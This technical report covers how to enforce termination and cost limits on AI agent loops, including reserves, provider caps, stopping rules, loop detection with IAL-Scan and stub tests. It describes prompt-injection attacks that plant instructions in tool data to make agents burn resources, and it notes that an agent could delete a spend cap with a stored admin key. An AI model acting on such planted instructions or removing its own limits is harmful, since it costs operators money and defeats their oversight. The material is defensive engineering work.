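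Parallel calls need one more rule, because ten calls that each receive the whole remaining budget as their cap can spend it ten times over. The scaffold should set aside the worst-case cost of each call before sending it. Let $H$ be the total set aside for calls in progress. A new call with worst case $k$ may start only if

$$S + H + k \le B$$

Starting the call raises $H$ by $k$. When the reply arrives, $H$ falls by $k$ and $S$ rises by the actual cost, which is at most $k$. So $S + H$ never exceeds $B$, and neither does the spending. Some money sits idle during the call, since a call that sets aside 30 cents may use only two.

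Spending can still exceed the limit if the scaffold counts input tokens slightly differently from the model service, or if a tool that buys something or calls a paid service costs more than expected. An operator can leave a margin for differences in token counts and give each paid tool its own cap.

Before every call, the scaffold should recalculate the timeout as the smaller of the usual timeout and the time the run has left. Bhardwaj and colleagues' program at one point calculated the remaining time only once, when it set up the loop, and passed the same figure to every attempt. With a limit of 120 seconds, an attempt that began at second 119 could have run until second 239.

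### Keeping a reserve for the end

Stopping an agent at a hard limit can waste the work it has done. If the scaffold records only that the time ran out, the next run starts from the same place with the same budget and may fail in the same way. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that a task too long for one run can then never finish, however many times the operator runs it. Giving the agent an extra turn to summarize its work would help, but the run would then exceed the stated limit by however long the summary takes.

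Their solution is to take the time for the summary out of the limit. The operator declares a limit $W$ and a reserve $r$, which must be less than half of $W$:

$$\underbrace{(W - r)}_{\text{work}} + \underbrace{r}_{\text{handoff}} = W$$

With $W = 15$ minutes and $r = 2$, the scaffold starts no attempt after minute 13 and cuts off any attempt still running then. The worker then gets one turn of at most two minutes to write a handoff note saying what it did and what remains. If this turn hangs or produces nothing, the run still ends with the status it would have had without the turn. The kill switch skips the handoff because it is meant to stop everything immediately.

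The time limit $W$ doesn't cut off the gate, the independent check of the work, because a half-finished check gives neither a pass nor a failure. If the limit did cut it off, the operator would have paid for the work without learning whether it was good. The gate has its own timeout $G$, so the whole run ends within $W + G$. If $W$ is 15 minutes and $G$ is three, that is 18 minutes. In the system that Bhardwaj and colleagues released, $G$ equals $W$, so the worst case is 30 minutes, twice what an operator might take to be the limit. They suggest a shorter gate timeout for anyone who wants to reduce the total.

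The proof covers only elapsed time. An operator can also set a token budget, but the proposition doesn't limit how far a run may exceed it. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers on many machines, has long had a setting that ends a job at a deadline whatever its code is doing. Their scheme adds the reserve and the exemption for the check.

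A reserve works for money too, but it has to grow during the run because the model must read the conversation to write a summary. After 100 steps, that reading may cost as much as dozens of early steps.

### Why a step budget is a poor limit on cost

Because the scaffold resends the whole conversation with every call, step $t$ reads $at$ tokens if each step adds $a$. A run of $n$ steps then reads

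$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} a\,t = \frac{a\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens in total. With $a = 2{,}000$, 100 steps read 10.1 million tokens and 200 steps read 40.2 million. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the cost of reading.

A step budget of 200 is therefore about four times as expensive as a budget of 100, and the last step costs 200 times as much as the first. Large context windows let the cost of each step keep growing for longer. With a window of 200,000 tokens, the scaffold would have to shorten this conversation at around step 100. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released to developers in April 2026, accepts a million tokens, enough for about 500 steps.

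In the 2026 edition of a list of security risks, OWASP (2026), a non-profit foundation, estimates how the cost per turn grows over a session. SC Media quotes the estimate as a rise from about $0.001 for the first turn to about $0.50 by turn 100. If the cost rises evenly, the 100 turns cost about $25 in total. OWASP warns that each request stays too small to trigger a rate limit, while many long sessions together can cost hundreds of dollars.

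Compaction makes the total number of tokens read grow linearly with the number of steps. If the scaffold shortens the conversation whenever it passes 100,000 tokens, the model never reads much more than that in one step, so it reads at most about 20 million tokens over 200 steps, plus the tokens used for summarizing. The agent may then repeat itself more often, as Chen and colleagues found.

Caching lowers the price of each token. The service keeps its processed form of the text at the start of a request and reuses it if the next request starts with the same text. Anthropic charges a fraction of the normal input price for such tokens. If that fraction is $\varphi$, a run of $n$ steps costs as much as reading

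$$a\,n + \varphi\,\frac{a\,n(n-1)}{2}$$

tokens at full price, ignoring any fee for storing text in the cache. The first term is the new text and the second is the old text. The table uses $\varphi = 1/10$ as an example and the earlier price of $2 per million input tokens. It leaves out the cost of output.

| Steps | Tokens read | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.1 million | $20.20 | $2.38 |
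| 200 | 40.2 million | $80.40 | $8.76 |
| 500 | 250.5 million | $501.00 | $51.90 |

Caching makes these runs about nine times cheaper, but the cost still grows with the square of the number of steps. The saving also applies only to text that is still in the cache. Compaction changes the early part of the conversation, so the service charges full price on the next call for the changed text and everything after it. Services also delete cached text after a while. Since May 2026, OpenAI has kept it for 24 hours by default for customers without a zero-data-retention arrangement, so it would charge full price for the whole history of a run that resumes after waiting over a weekend for an approval.

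Caching makes rate limits less effective at slowing down a runaway agent. Anthropic doesn't count tokens read from the cache towards most limits on input per minute. In its example, a limit of two million input tokens a minute lets ten million through when 80% of them come from the cache.

To control the cost of a run, the scaffold needs a limit on money or tokens as well as a step budget. This limit plays the same role as the fuel in the earlier proofs.

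### Sources that keep asking for more

The cost of a step also depends on how much work the tools' output gives the agent. *Agentic Resource Consumption*, an entry in MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, covers attackers who plant instructions in a prompt or in a tool's data to make an agent issue needless or expensive calls. One example is an instruction to summarise the same text 1,000 times.

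OWASP uses the term "unbounded consumption" for the wider problem of applications that lack proper controls on the resources they use. The problem rose from tenth place in OWASP's 2025 list to sixth in 2026, according to SC Media. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* already recommended timeouts, request limits and per-user quotas.

Forcepoint tested a scenario from the 2026 list with a simulated research assistant. The assistant looked up a topic in a source that an attacker had altered, and each lookup returned a long list of related topics to investigate. With no limit on the number of calls or the depth of the research, the assistant made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10. A second version had both limits and a "circuit breaker", which stops the run when the number of follow-up tasks grows too fast. It made one call and spent $0.02.

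Forcepoint, which sells security products, chose both the cap of 500 calls and the price of two cents per call that produce the $10 figure. A cap of 5,000 calls would have produced $100. Forcepoint also simulated the tool lookup, and it told SC Media that it had not yet seen such an attack in the real world. The comparison measures only cost, and an agent that stops after one call may not have done much research.

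The mechanism is still plausible, because nothing in the simple agent loop limits how many further topics a source may suggest. TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?* reports Forcepoint's view that a badly configured automation is enough to cause the problem, even without an attacker. A step budget alone doesn't limit the number of tool calls, since one output can request many. The scaffold also has to cap the calls per step, or count each call against a budget for the run.

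### Provider caps and alerts

Model providers offer their own limits, which still work when the scaffold has a bug. An operator has to check whether such a limit is a cap, which makes further requests fail, or an alert, which only sends a message. OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes both, and Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* makes the same distinction. OpenAI added its caps, which it calls hard limits, in July 2026.

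| Provider | Control | At the limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Spend alert | Sends a message | Requests continue |
| OpenAI | Hard monthly limit for an organisation or project | Requests fail | Spending can slightly exceed the limit |
| Anthropic | Monthly limit for an organisation or workspace (a subdivision of it) | Requests fail | A limit on the default workspace may miss some usage, such as Anthropic's hosted agents |
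| Google Cloud | Alerts-only budget | Sends a message | Requests continue |
| Google Cloud | Monthly cap on one service in one project | New requests pause | Requests already in progress finish, and the customer pays for them |

Spending can exceed a provider's cap, as it can a scaffold's budget, because the cost is known only after the work is done. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* reports a delay of about ten minutes in enforcing caps on its Gemini models, and customers pay for what they use in that time. An operator whose agents spend $10 a minute could pay about $100 beyond the cap. Google Cloud advises customers to set the cap slightly below the most they can afford.

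All these caps are monthly, so they limit the damage from a runaway agent but not the cost of one run. Anthropic also sets its own cap for each customer level, from $500 a month for the lowest standard level to $200,000 for the highest, but most operators will want a lower one. If a cap covers a whole organisation, one agent that uses it up also stops everyone else's work. Giving each agent a separate project with its own cap avoids this. Anthropic offers companies a gateway for its coding agent that checks each developer's cap on every request.

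The scaffold should end the run when a customer reaches the monthly cap for its level on Anthropic's service. The service then returns the same type of error as when requests arrive too quickly, but without the usual instruction on how long to wait. Retries fail until the next month begins or Anthropic raises the cap, so a scaffold that retries without counting the attempts could go on for weeks, using no tokens. The scaffold can tell the two cases apart by a code in the error.

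A provider can also change what a spending limit does. When OpenAI introduced monthly limits for projects, Willison (2024), in the blog post *OpenAI*, quoted a statement on the settings page that the service would reject requests beyond the limit. Users later complained in the forum thread *Monthly Budget Limit Silently removed* that OpenAI had turned the cap for whole organisations into an alert without telling them. In another thread, *Project limits not being respected*, a user wrote that OpenAI's support staff had confirmed that project limits now only sent notifications, and that the documentation was wrong. These are users' accounts, but an operator can test the setting by giving a spare project a one-dollar cap and spending past it.

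The agent must also have no way to change the cap. According to OpenAI's *Spend Limit*, anyone with an administrator's key can delete an organisation's hard spending limit with a single request. If an agent can run shell commands on a computer where such a key is stored, one of its outputs could remove the cap.

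## Choosing the limits and ending a run that reaches them

The termination proofs hold for any finite limit, whether 20 steps or 20,000, so they don't help an operator choose one. A low limit cuts off runs that would have finished the task, while a high limit makes the operator pay for more steps in runs that are stuck. The operator can estimate both effects from records of earlier runs.

### Picking a number from recorded runs

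The operator first records runs under a limit well above any they might choose. Runs recorded under a limit of 40 steps can't include a success at step 50, so they would make 40 look sufficient. The operator then finds a high quantile of the lengths of the successful runs, such as the 95% quantile, which is the number of steps within which 95% of them finished. Finally, the operator works out how much each additional success costs as the limit rises.

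Suppose a coding agent has made 1,000 runs with a limit of 100 steps, and each step costs 10 cents. It succeeded in 920 runs, and the other 80 were still going at step 100. We assume that runs that succeed within a 20-step band use 10 of those steps on average.

| Limit rises | Extra successes | Share of all successes inside the new limit | Extra steps | Cost per extra success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
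| From 0 to 20 | 680 | 73.9% | 13,200 | $1.94 |
| From 20 to 40 | 190 | 94.6% | 4,500 | $2.37 |
| From 40 to 60 | 32 | 98.0% | 2,280 | $7.13 |
| From 60 to 80 | 12 | 99.3% | 1,840 | $15.33 |
| From 80 to 100 | 6 | 100% | 1,660 | $27.67 |

For the third row, 32 runs succeed after about 10 extra steps each, while the 18 runs that succeed later and the 80 stuck runs each use all 20, for a total of $320 + 360 + 1{,}600 = 2{,}280$ steps. If a finished task is worth $10 to the operator, the limit should be 60. A 95% rule would have set the limit just above 40 and lost most of the 32 successes that cost $7.13 each. Under a 99% rule, the operator would have paid about $15 each for some tasks worth $10. The quantile is a reasonable first guess, but the final limit should depend on whether each additional success costs less than it is worth.

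Most of the cost in the lower rows comes from the stuck runs. If the scaffold could recognise half of them by step 60, raising the limit from 60 to 80 would cost $8.67 per extra success and be worth doing. The flat price of 10 cents also makes high limits look less expensive than they are when the scaffold resends a growing conversation. Later steps then cost more, so the best limit is lower.

An operator with few records can set the limit at the length of the longest successful run. If $n$ successful runs are independent draws from the same distribution, the next successful run is longer than all of them with probability at most $1/(n+1)$, which is 5% for 19 runs. Different kinds of task need separate records. Narrative, whose platform runs agents, calls a cap of three rounds sensible for trivial prompts and says multi-step research often needs eight to 15. The operator should measure again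 after changing the model.

Time limits need to be based on how long real agents take. Bhardwaj and colleagues published a catalogue of 69 loops, 65 of which allowed a total of 60 seconds for ten attempts. Their tests didn't expose the problem because the demonstration worker needed only about 0.4 seconds per attempt. When they timed 31 turns by four real agents, the median was 48.3 seconds, so ten median turns would take about eight minutes. They reset the limits to 90 seconds per attempt, the 75th percentile of 72.5 seconds rounded up, plus the reserve for a handoff note. That percentile was the same in two rounds of measurement, while the slowest turn went from 177.6 to 270.6 seconds. All the attempts share one total, so a slow turn can use time left over from faster ones.

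A high limit on attempts has another cost when a gate judges each attempt. Suppose the worker never produces good work and the gate wrongly accepts a bad result with probability $\alpha$, independently each time. The chance that one of $m$ attempts gets through is

$$1 - (1-\alpha)^m$$

With $\alpha = 0.02$, this is about 6% for three attempts and 18% for ten. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect the real figure may be higher, because a worker that adapts to each rejection may get better at passing the gate without getting better at the task.

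### Stopping a run that makes no progress

The no-progress window described earlier ends a run after at most $\min\{m, w + j^*\}$ attempts, where $m$ is the maximum number of attempts, $j^*$ is the number of the last attempt that changed the evidence, and $w$ is the number of further attempts allowed without a change. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this with $m = 10$ and $w = 3$, using a worker that stalled after a set number of productive attempts.

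| Productive attempts before the stall | Total attempts, both predicted and observed | Saving against the maximum of ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 7 |
| One | 4 | 6 |
| Two | 5 | 5 |
| Four | 7 | 3 |

All four predictions held, as did all nine in the earlier test of the maximum with defective records. The worker was again a deterministic stand-in, so the results don't show how often real agents stall. The test script had to produce one run that finished and one that stalled before reporting any figures, so that a program that ran nothing could not report perfect agreement. At the median turn of 48.3 seconds, avoiding seven attempts saves nearly six minutes.

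The window can only shorten a run. If the progress measure is useless, for instance because it includes a timestamp that changes at every step, the window never takes effect and the run still ends at $m$. A measure that misses real progress does more harm. An agent may read ten files before its first edit, and a three-step window based only on test results would end that run too early. The operator can find the longest stretch without measured progress in each recorded successful run and set $w$ to a high quantile of these lengths.

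The measure should track progress toward the goal, not activity. In *Knowing When to Stop*, a post for the investment firm a16z, Li (2026) describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to bring a web page to a score of 100 on Lighthouse, a tool that rates web pages. Li had added a 2.2-second delay that kept the score at about 89. The first $1.40 raised the score from 26 to 89. The agent spent the other $2.84, 67% of the total, compressing the page's code and rerunning Lighthouse without raising the score. A no-progress window based on changed files might never have ended the run, since the agent kept editing. One based on the best score so far would have ended it soon after the score reached 89. This was a single run with a goal that Li had made impossible, so the 67% is not an estimate of typical waste.

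### Stopping when the drafts stop changing

Writing tasks often have no tests or scores to watch. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* proposes comparing the drafts with each other. In its loop, a writer produces an answer from a question and some documents, a critic comments on it, and the writer tries again. An embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, maps draft $t$ to a list $e_t$ of 384 numbers. The distance between successive drafts is

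$$d_t = 1 - \cos(e_t, e_{t-1})$$

which is 0 when the lists point in the same direction. The loop stops when two distances in a row fall below 0.06. In one recorded case the question was whether cypress and ajuga are both genera. The drafts grew from 16 words to 162, with distances of 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007, and the rule stopped the loop after the fourth draft.

In the full version of the rule, the loop also stops if the critic approves the draft, if a quality score from a judge model stops rising, or after six rounds.

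The study used about 80 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one document. It tuned the thresholds on 20 and tested on the other 60. The same small model, with eight billion parameters, wrote, criticised and judged the drafts. For each question, the study generated all six rounds once and then worked out where each rule would have stopped, so it compared the rules on the same drafts. The baseline always ran six rounds and scored 0.670 on a quality scale from 0 to 1.

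| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Tokens compared with six rounds | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's approval | 6.0 | No change | 0.000 |
| Distance between drafts | 3.92 | 38% fewer | −0.004 |
| Full version with judge | 2.40 | 129% more | −0.004 |
| Always three rounds | 3.0 | 53% fewer | +0.001 |
| Always one round | 1.0 | 86% fewer | +0.030 |
| Best-scoring round, chosen with hindsight | 2.73 | 170% more | +0.115 |

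The distance rule saved 38% of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality. A stricter test to confirm that any loss was smaller than 0.02 was inconclusive because the judge's scores vary so much. The full version stopped soonest of the rules based on the drafts, but it cost more than twice as much as the baseline because it called the judge every round. The critic's approval never ended a run early.

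The simplest rules did best. Stopping after three rounds saved more than the distance rule at the same quality. Returning the first draft saved the most and scored highest of any rule that could work in practice. On these questions, an operator would have gained more by testing to find a good fixed limit than by comparing drafts. However, HotpotQA's answers are short, and a long report may improve over more rounds.

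Only the maximum, here six rounds, guarantees that the loop stops. Without it, drafts could alternate between two different answers forever, with a large distance each time. The distances in the study tended to fall, which supports its conjecture that the distance does not grow on average, but they fell at every round in only about 5% of the runs. Even a proof of the conjecture would not guarantee that the loop stops, because a distance that stays at 0.1 doesn't grow but never drops below 0.06.

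### Telling the model what is left

A scaffold can add a line such as "6 of 20 steps left" to every request. The line may help the model use its last steps well, but text in the prompt can't enforce a limit, so the scaffold still has to refuse the 21st call.

The scaffold can also use the remaining budget to choose the next action itself. Fang and colleagues built a controller of this kind for agents that answer questions by searching. At each step it scores three possible actions, which are searching, splitting the question into parts, and answering:

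$$\text{score} = \frac{\max(0,\ \text{progress} + \text{structure} - \text{penalty})}{\text{cost}}$$

Progress is an estimate of how much the action will help. Structure covers signs such as repeated searches or a missing link between two facts. The penalty depends on the action and the remaining budget, and it lowers the scores for searching and splitting when little budget is left. Fixed rules then adjust the scores, for example to prevent a premature answer, and the scaffold carries out the action with the highest score.

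Fang and colleagues counted every answer that exceeded its budget of tool calls or output tokens as a failure. They measured F1, the overlap between the words of an answer and those of the correct one, on four sets of questions. With Qwen3-32B and a budget of two tool calls and 300 tokens, the full controller averaged 0.52, against 0.41 for the plain search method it builds on. Removing the budget penalty lowered the average to 0.38, and removing any one of the other three parts lowered it to about 0.40. The parts seem to work only together, and these results do not clearly support Fang and colleagues' conclusion that the penalty matters most.

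The controller also reduced the average time per question from 20.9 to 15.2 seconds. Fang and colleagues compared it with other methods, including BATS, which keeps a record of the remaining budget in the agent's loop. The controller beat BATS in 10 of 16 combinations of question set and budget, but BATS still performed well at the larger budgets.

Raising the limits did not always produce better answers. On the Bamboogle question set, the controller's F1 was 0.60 with a budget of two tool calls and 300 tokens, but 0.56 with three calls and 500 tokens. Fang and colleagues suggest that the extra budget can lead to redundant searches or a worse final answer.

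### What agent frameworks do at the limit

Agent frameworks differ in what they count and what they return at the limit. LangGraph, LangChain's library for building agents as graphs, counts steps through the graph. The example agent in LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* alternates between a decision node and an action node, so each pass through its loop takes two steps, and a limit of 20 steps allows about ten passes.

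| Limit | What it counts | When the count starts again | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, `recursion_limit` | Steps through the graph | Each time a program starts the graph | Raises `GraphRecursionError` |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, `max_turns` | Passes through the loop | Each run | Raises `MaxTurnsExceeded`, or returns a fallback that the developer has written |
| Claude Agent SDK, `max_turns` | Steps with tool calls, plus the closing message | Each run, and each message that was waiting in the queue | Returns a result of type `error_max_turns` |
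| Claude Agent SDK, `max_budget_usd` | Money spent, including by subagents | When the user clears the conversation | Returns a result of type `error_max_budget_usd` |

LangGraph limits the number of steps by default, and according to LangChain's *GraphRecursionError*, a developer who needs more passes a higher limit, such as 1,000. The Claude kit sets no cap by default, though Anthropic calls a budget a good default for agents in production. A developer should set every limit explicitly, because a default can change with a new release.

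The meaning of a setting can change too. In Anthropic's earlier documentation, only steps with tool calls counted towards `max_turns`, but the current advice is to allow one more for the closing message. In Anthropic's example, an agent repairs three failing tests in four steps, the last of which is the closing message. A limit of three was enough under the old description, but under the current one the run ends with an error and no closing message, although the tests already pass.

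Microsoft's Agent Framework has a component called the Harness, which Bhardwaj and colleagues examined in August 2026. It limits how many times a model can call functions within one request, but this doesn't bound a job that makes many requests. The Harness can also rerun an agent based on an evaluator's judgment or a rule in the developer's code, a feature Microsoft marked as experimental. Bhardwaj and colleagues found no documented limit on tokens or elapsed time that would stop the work partway.

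### Ending an exhausted run

A program that reads a run's result has to be able to tell whether the run finished or hit a limit. In OpenAI's example of a fallback, the developer's function returns a message asking the user to narrow the request, and that message arrives as the run's final output, just as a real answer would. A person will understand it, but a program that passes the output to the next task will treat it as finished work. Anthropic's SDK is safer because the result of a run that ended at a limit has an error type and no final text.

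Exhaustion also needs a recorded cause. Narrative gives two possible causes for its own error, a cap that is too low and a model that is looping, and only the first calls for a higher cap. The scaffold can store what is needed to tell them apart:

```
outcome: exhausted
limit: steps (60 of 60)
last new best result: step 23
files changed: 4
unfinished actions: 1
handoff note: run-118/handoff.md
```

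This invented run made no progress after step 23, so it was probably stuck. If the last new best result had come at step 58, the limit might well have been too low.

Without such details, people can misread why a run used up its attempts. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran four commercial agents on the same tasks. Three finished on their first attempt, while the fourth used up all four attempts on every task. The researchers' set-up was at fault, though the results made the fourth agent look worse than the others. They had not given it permission to write files, and it worked in a separate folder that the gate never read. A count of changed files would have shown zero after every attempt.

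The scaffold should save results during the run. In the forum thread *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a user of OpenAI's kit reported that the error left no way to retrieve the final output or the last tool result, although the agent had done some of the work. In LangGraph, the developer's code can avoid this by checking `remaining_steps`, the number of steps left, and returning the current state before the error occurs. This check does not depend on the model.

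Reserving part of the time limit for a handoff note lets the next run continue from where this one ended. Bhardwaj and colleagues also ask for a note when the no-progress window ends a run, because a stuck worker's account of what it has tried may be the most useful note. The note may be wrong because the model writes it. In the earlier example of 40 files, the scaffold has a record of which files passed their tests, so it should attach that list and let the model add what it tried on the rest.

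Some actions may be half finished when the limit arrives. Suppose an agent handling a complaint refunds a customer in one step and marks the order as refunded in the next. If the run ends between the two, the next run finds an order without a refund and may pay again. The scaffold can reduce this risk in several ways:

- It can offer a single tool that does both actions, so that no limit falls between them.
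- It can keep changes in a separate copy until the gate accepts them, and discard the copy if the run is exhausted. This suits code and documents.
- It can write down each outside action before starting it and record the outcome afterwards. At the end of the run, any action without an outcome goes on the list of unfinished actions for a person or the next run to check.
- It can attach a unique number to each payment, if the payment service refuses to process the same number twice.

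Some actions cannot be undone. A new charge can reverse a refund, but nobody can recall an email that the customer has read. For actions like the email, the scaffold can only report what happened.

### Granting more budget

Extending runs that reach the step limit is worthwhile only when something separates the promising runs from the stuck ones. In the invented data, 98 runs were still going at step 60, and 18 of them would have succeeded by step 100. Giving all 98 up to 40 more steps would take 3,500 steps, or about $19 for each extra success, which is too much for a task worth $10. If a person reading the handoff notes could pick out 60 of the 80 stuck runs and refuse to extend them, the cost would fall to about $6 per extra success, plus the reader's time.

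Extending a run automatically whenever it reaches its limit removes the limit, unless the number of extensions is fixed. A supervising program that catches the error and restarts the agent is itself a loop, and if nothing counts its passes, an agent limited to 60 steps can run 60 more each time, without end. The forum user tried a small version of this by catching `MaxTurnsExceeded` and running one more round of tool calls, and got the same error. Automatic credit top-ups remove a limit in the same way. With a fixed number of extensions, the total is bounded. A run with 60 steps and two possible extensions of 40 can take 140 steps, and the operator should authorise all 140 from the start, because any run may reach that total.

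The decision to grant more must also lie outside the model's control. In Li's experiment, a second model judged whether the page had reached its goal. Claude correctly identified the delay and declared the goal impossible at around the fifth try, but the judging model sent it back 14 times, in effect granting more each time. The judging model alone cost $0.67, nearly half of what the useful part of the run had cost. Such a judge can be useful if the number of rounds is fixed and its verdicts cannot add to it.

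Ordinary messages can also act as grants of more turns. In Anthropic's kit, a message that was still waiting when a turn limit took effect starts a new count of turns, while the money spent keeps adding up. That is reasonable when a person sends the message, since they have chosen to continue. If another program sends the messages, the turn limit applies to each message separately, and only the money limit bounds the whole session.

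A grant of more budget should therefore come from a person or from code that the agent's tools can't change, and the scaffold should record who gave it, how much it was and the new total. The new run should start with the old run's spending already counted. Anthropic warns that after a crash the final result may show a cost of zero, and a scaffold that resumes from that figure would give the agent its whole budget again.

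## Checking that the code enforces the limits

A proof that an agent loop stops may not hold for the actual code, which may contain another loop that the proof left out or lack the line that enforces a limit. A reviewer therefore has to find every loop in the code and then test each limit on the running program.

### How IAL-Scan finds loops

Searching the code for `while` misses many agent loops. In LangGraph, a developer can create a loop by adding an edge from a later node back to an earlier one. In AutoGen, a framework for conversations between agents, the loop may be a group chat in which the agents keep answering each other. Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan (IAL stands for "infinite agentic loop") to find such loops in Python projects that use any of eight agent frameworks. It analyses the code without running it:

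1. It parses the files and records loops, retries, exits and limits, calls to models, tools and agents, and lines that add to stored data such as the conversation. Rules for each framework translate its own commands, such as adding an edge, into the same terms.
2. It connects these parts in a graph whose edges show how one part can lead to another.
3. It sets the exits and limits aside and looks for cycles, meaning groups of parts that can all lead back to one another. It keeps a cycle if a run of the agent can reach it and if it makes costly calls or adds to stored data. It drops harmless cycles, such as loops that read a list page by page.
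4. It works out what decides whether each cycle continues, such as a fixed rule, the model's output, a tool's result or an error. It then checks whether a limit covers that cycle.

A language model, GPT-5.5, then reviews the remaining candidates. It can only remove candidates, and IAL-Scan accepts a removal only if the code supports the model's reason.

The bisheng function described at the start of the report shows how this works.

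| Code in the function | What IAL-Scan records |
|---|---|
| `while finish_reason is None or finish_reason == "tool_calls"` | A loop that the model's output can keep going |
| `self.llm._generate(...)` | A costly call |
| `messages.append(...)` | Stored data that grows |
| The loop ends on any other finish reason | An exit that depends on the model's output |
| No maximum number of calls and no timeout | No limit |

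The cycle goes from the loop to the model call, to the growing list of messages, and back. IAL-Scan records the exit but doesn't count it as a limit, because it depends on the model's output. If the service's reply contains no finish reason, `finish_reason` is `None` and the function calls the model again, so a fault in the service could also keep the loop running.

### What IAL-Scan found

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 public GitHub repositories of agent applications, each with at least one star. Its code analysis found 340 candidate failures in 264 projects, and GPT-5.5 narrowed them to 74. Two of the researchers read each of the 74 and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. The other six loops had limits that IAL-Scan had not recognised, such as a counter outside the loop body.

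| Pattern | Failures | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries without a limit | 17 | 10 |
| Tool-call loops without a limit | 16 | 11 |
| Multi-agent chats without a limit on turns | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow loops without an effective limit | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the loop without a limit | 7 | 2 |
| Loops through agent runs, delegation or evaluators | 5 | 4 |

Retry loops are easy to overlook because developers write them to make a program more reliable. In the project LiteRAG, a planner asks a model for a plan, discards any parsing error, and tries again until a reply parses. A model whose replies never parse would keep this loop running forever. If the program rejects a plan, it returns to the same model call.

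NVIDIA publishes a blueprint for a virtual assistant that other developers can build on. One of its functions works roughly like this:

```
while True:
    result = call_model(messages)
    if result.tool_calls or result.text:
        return result
    messages.append("Respond with a real output.")
```

Retrying after an empty reply is sensible, but the code doesn't count the retries. Each empty reply also adds a message to the conversation, so the next call costs slightly more. An outer limit may not stop the loop. LangGraph's default limit counts steps through the graph, so if a function like this is one node, all its retries happen within a single step. Replacing `while True` with `for attempt in range(3)` and returning an error after the third empty reply would fix this.

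### A limit on the wrong loop

A limit can work perfectly and still leave the run without one. Suppose a worker agent writes a draft and an evaluator agent judges it:

```
while True:
    draft = run(worker, max_turns=10)
    verdict = run(evaluator, max_turns=1)
    if verdict.text == "accept":
        return draft
```

A reviewer searching this code for limits will find two, but each call to `run` starts a new count, so the worker gets ten more turns after every rejection. If the evaluator never accepts a draft, execution never ends. The worker's limit covers only the cycle between the worker and its tools, and the endless cycle passes through the evaluator. IAL-Scan also checks which cycle a limit covers.

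Replacing `while True` with `for round in range(5)` limits the run to $5 \times (10 + 1) = 55$ model calls. The limit on turns is still necessary, because without it the worker might never finish its first draft.

A reviewer can check a small scaffold by hand:

1. Draw the parts of the program as boxes and add an arrow wherever one part can lead to another.
2. Cross out every arrow that uses up a limited count which nothing ever restores.
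3. Cross out every arrow whose count goes back up only when the run follows an arrow that is already crossed out. Repeat until no more arrows qualify.
4. Look for cycles among the arrows that remain.

If no cycle remains and every call returns, the run must end. The order in which the reviewer crosses out arrows gives the order of priority in a lexicographic ranking function. In the repaired example, the reviewer first crosses out the arrow from the evaluator back to the worker, which the run can follow only four times. Because the count for the arrow from the worker's tools back to its model restarts only with a new round, the reviewer can cross out that arrow next, which leaves no cycle.

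### Why 68 is a minimum

The 68 failures don't tell us how common such loops are. Dividing 47 projects by 6,549 gives 0.7%, but the true share is probably higher, since IAL-Scan misses some failures:

- Hou and colleagues also searched the 264 projects with two simpler methods based on GPT-5.5, and found seven failures that IAL-Scan had missed. They did not search the other 6,285 projects this way.
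- IAL-Scan can only analyse Python, and it knows only eight frameworks.
- It treats a limit that depends on configuration as covering the loop, although an operator may be able to switch such a limit off.
- The review by GPT-5.5 varies. Three runs on the same 340 candidates kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures.

The failures were also confirmed by reading code, so the count covers loops that could run forever, and we don't know how many ever have.

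One of the simpler methods was to ask Codex to inspect each project. It found 50 of the 68 failures, but it reported 140 in total and hit its time or error limit in 75 projects. The comparison favours IAL-Scan because the 68 failures are the ones IAL-Scan had found. Asking a coding agent to list every loop is still an easy second check for a reviewer with one project.

Some developers define agents in configuration files instead of code. *$\lambda_A$* describes a checker that warns when such a file gives an agent no way to stop, and separately when only a maximum number of iterations would stop it. Of 663 configurations from GitHub, 86 set such a maximum. The checker also accepts ways to stop that don't count as limits if the model can output anything. For example, a group chat passes if the configuration names a function that recognises a closing message, although the agents may never write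 one.

### Replacing the model with a stub

Tests with a good model rarely reach the limits. GPT-6 Astra finished all 334 of its tasks in Yu and colleagues' experiment, so runs like those would not show whether the cap worked. Testers can replace the model with a stub, a short piece of ordinary code that returns whatever outputs they choose. The scaffold passes only if it stops no matter what the stub returns.

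```
class Stub:
    def __init__(self, choose_output):
        self.choose_output = choose_output
        self.calls = 0

    def __call__(self, messages):
        self.calls += 1
        if self.calls > 200:
            raise Exception("limit not enforced")
        return self.choose_output(self.calls)

stub = Stub(lambda n: tool_call("read_file", f"{n}.txt"))
result = run_agent(task, max_steps=20, call_model=stub)
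assert result == EXHAUSTED and stub.calls == 20
```

The stub counts its own calls because the scaffold's counter may be broken. It raises an error after 200 calls so that a missing limit makes the test fail. A scaffold that catches every error and retries would retry after this one too, so the test also needs a timeout.

| What the stub returns | Correct result with a limit of 20 steps | Fault it can expose |
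|---|---|---|
| A valid tool call with new inputs each time | Exhaustion after 20 calls | A missing limit, or a limit on the wrong loop |
| Text the scaffold can't parse | Exhaustion after 20 calls | Retries that don't count as steps |
| A claim that the task is done, while a gate rejects all work | Exhaustion after 20 calls | Closing messages that don't count as steps, or a scaffold that believes the claim |
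| The same tool call every time | An early end, if the scaffold has a no-progress window | A window that never takes effect |

The first test varies its inputs so that a no-progress window doesn't end the run early. Bhardwaj and colleagues use the third test, with a worker that always reports it is done and a gate that always rejects the work. The run must end as HALT, never DONE. Stubs can replace tools too, such as one that sleeps for an hour to test the timeout.

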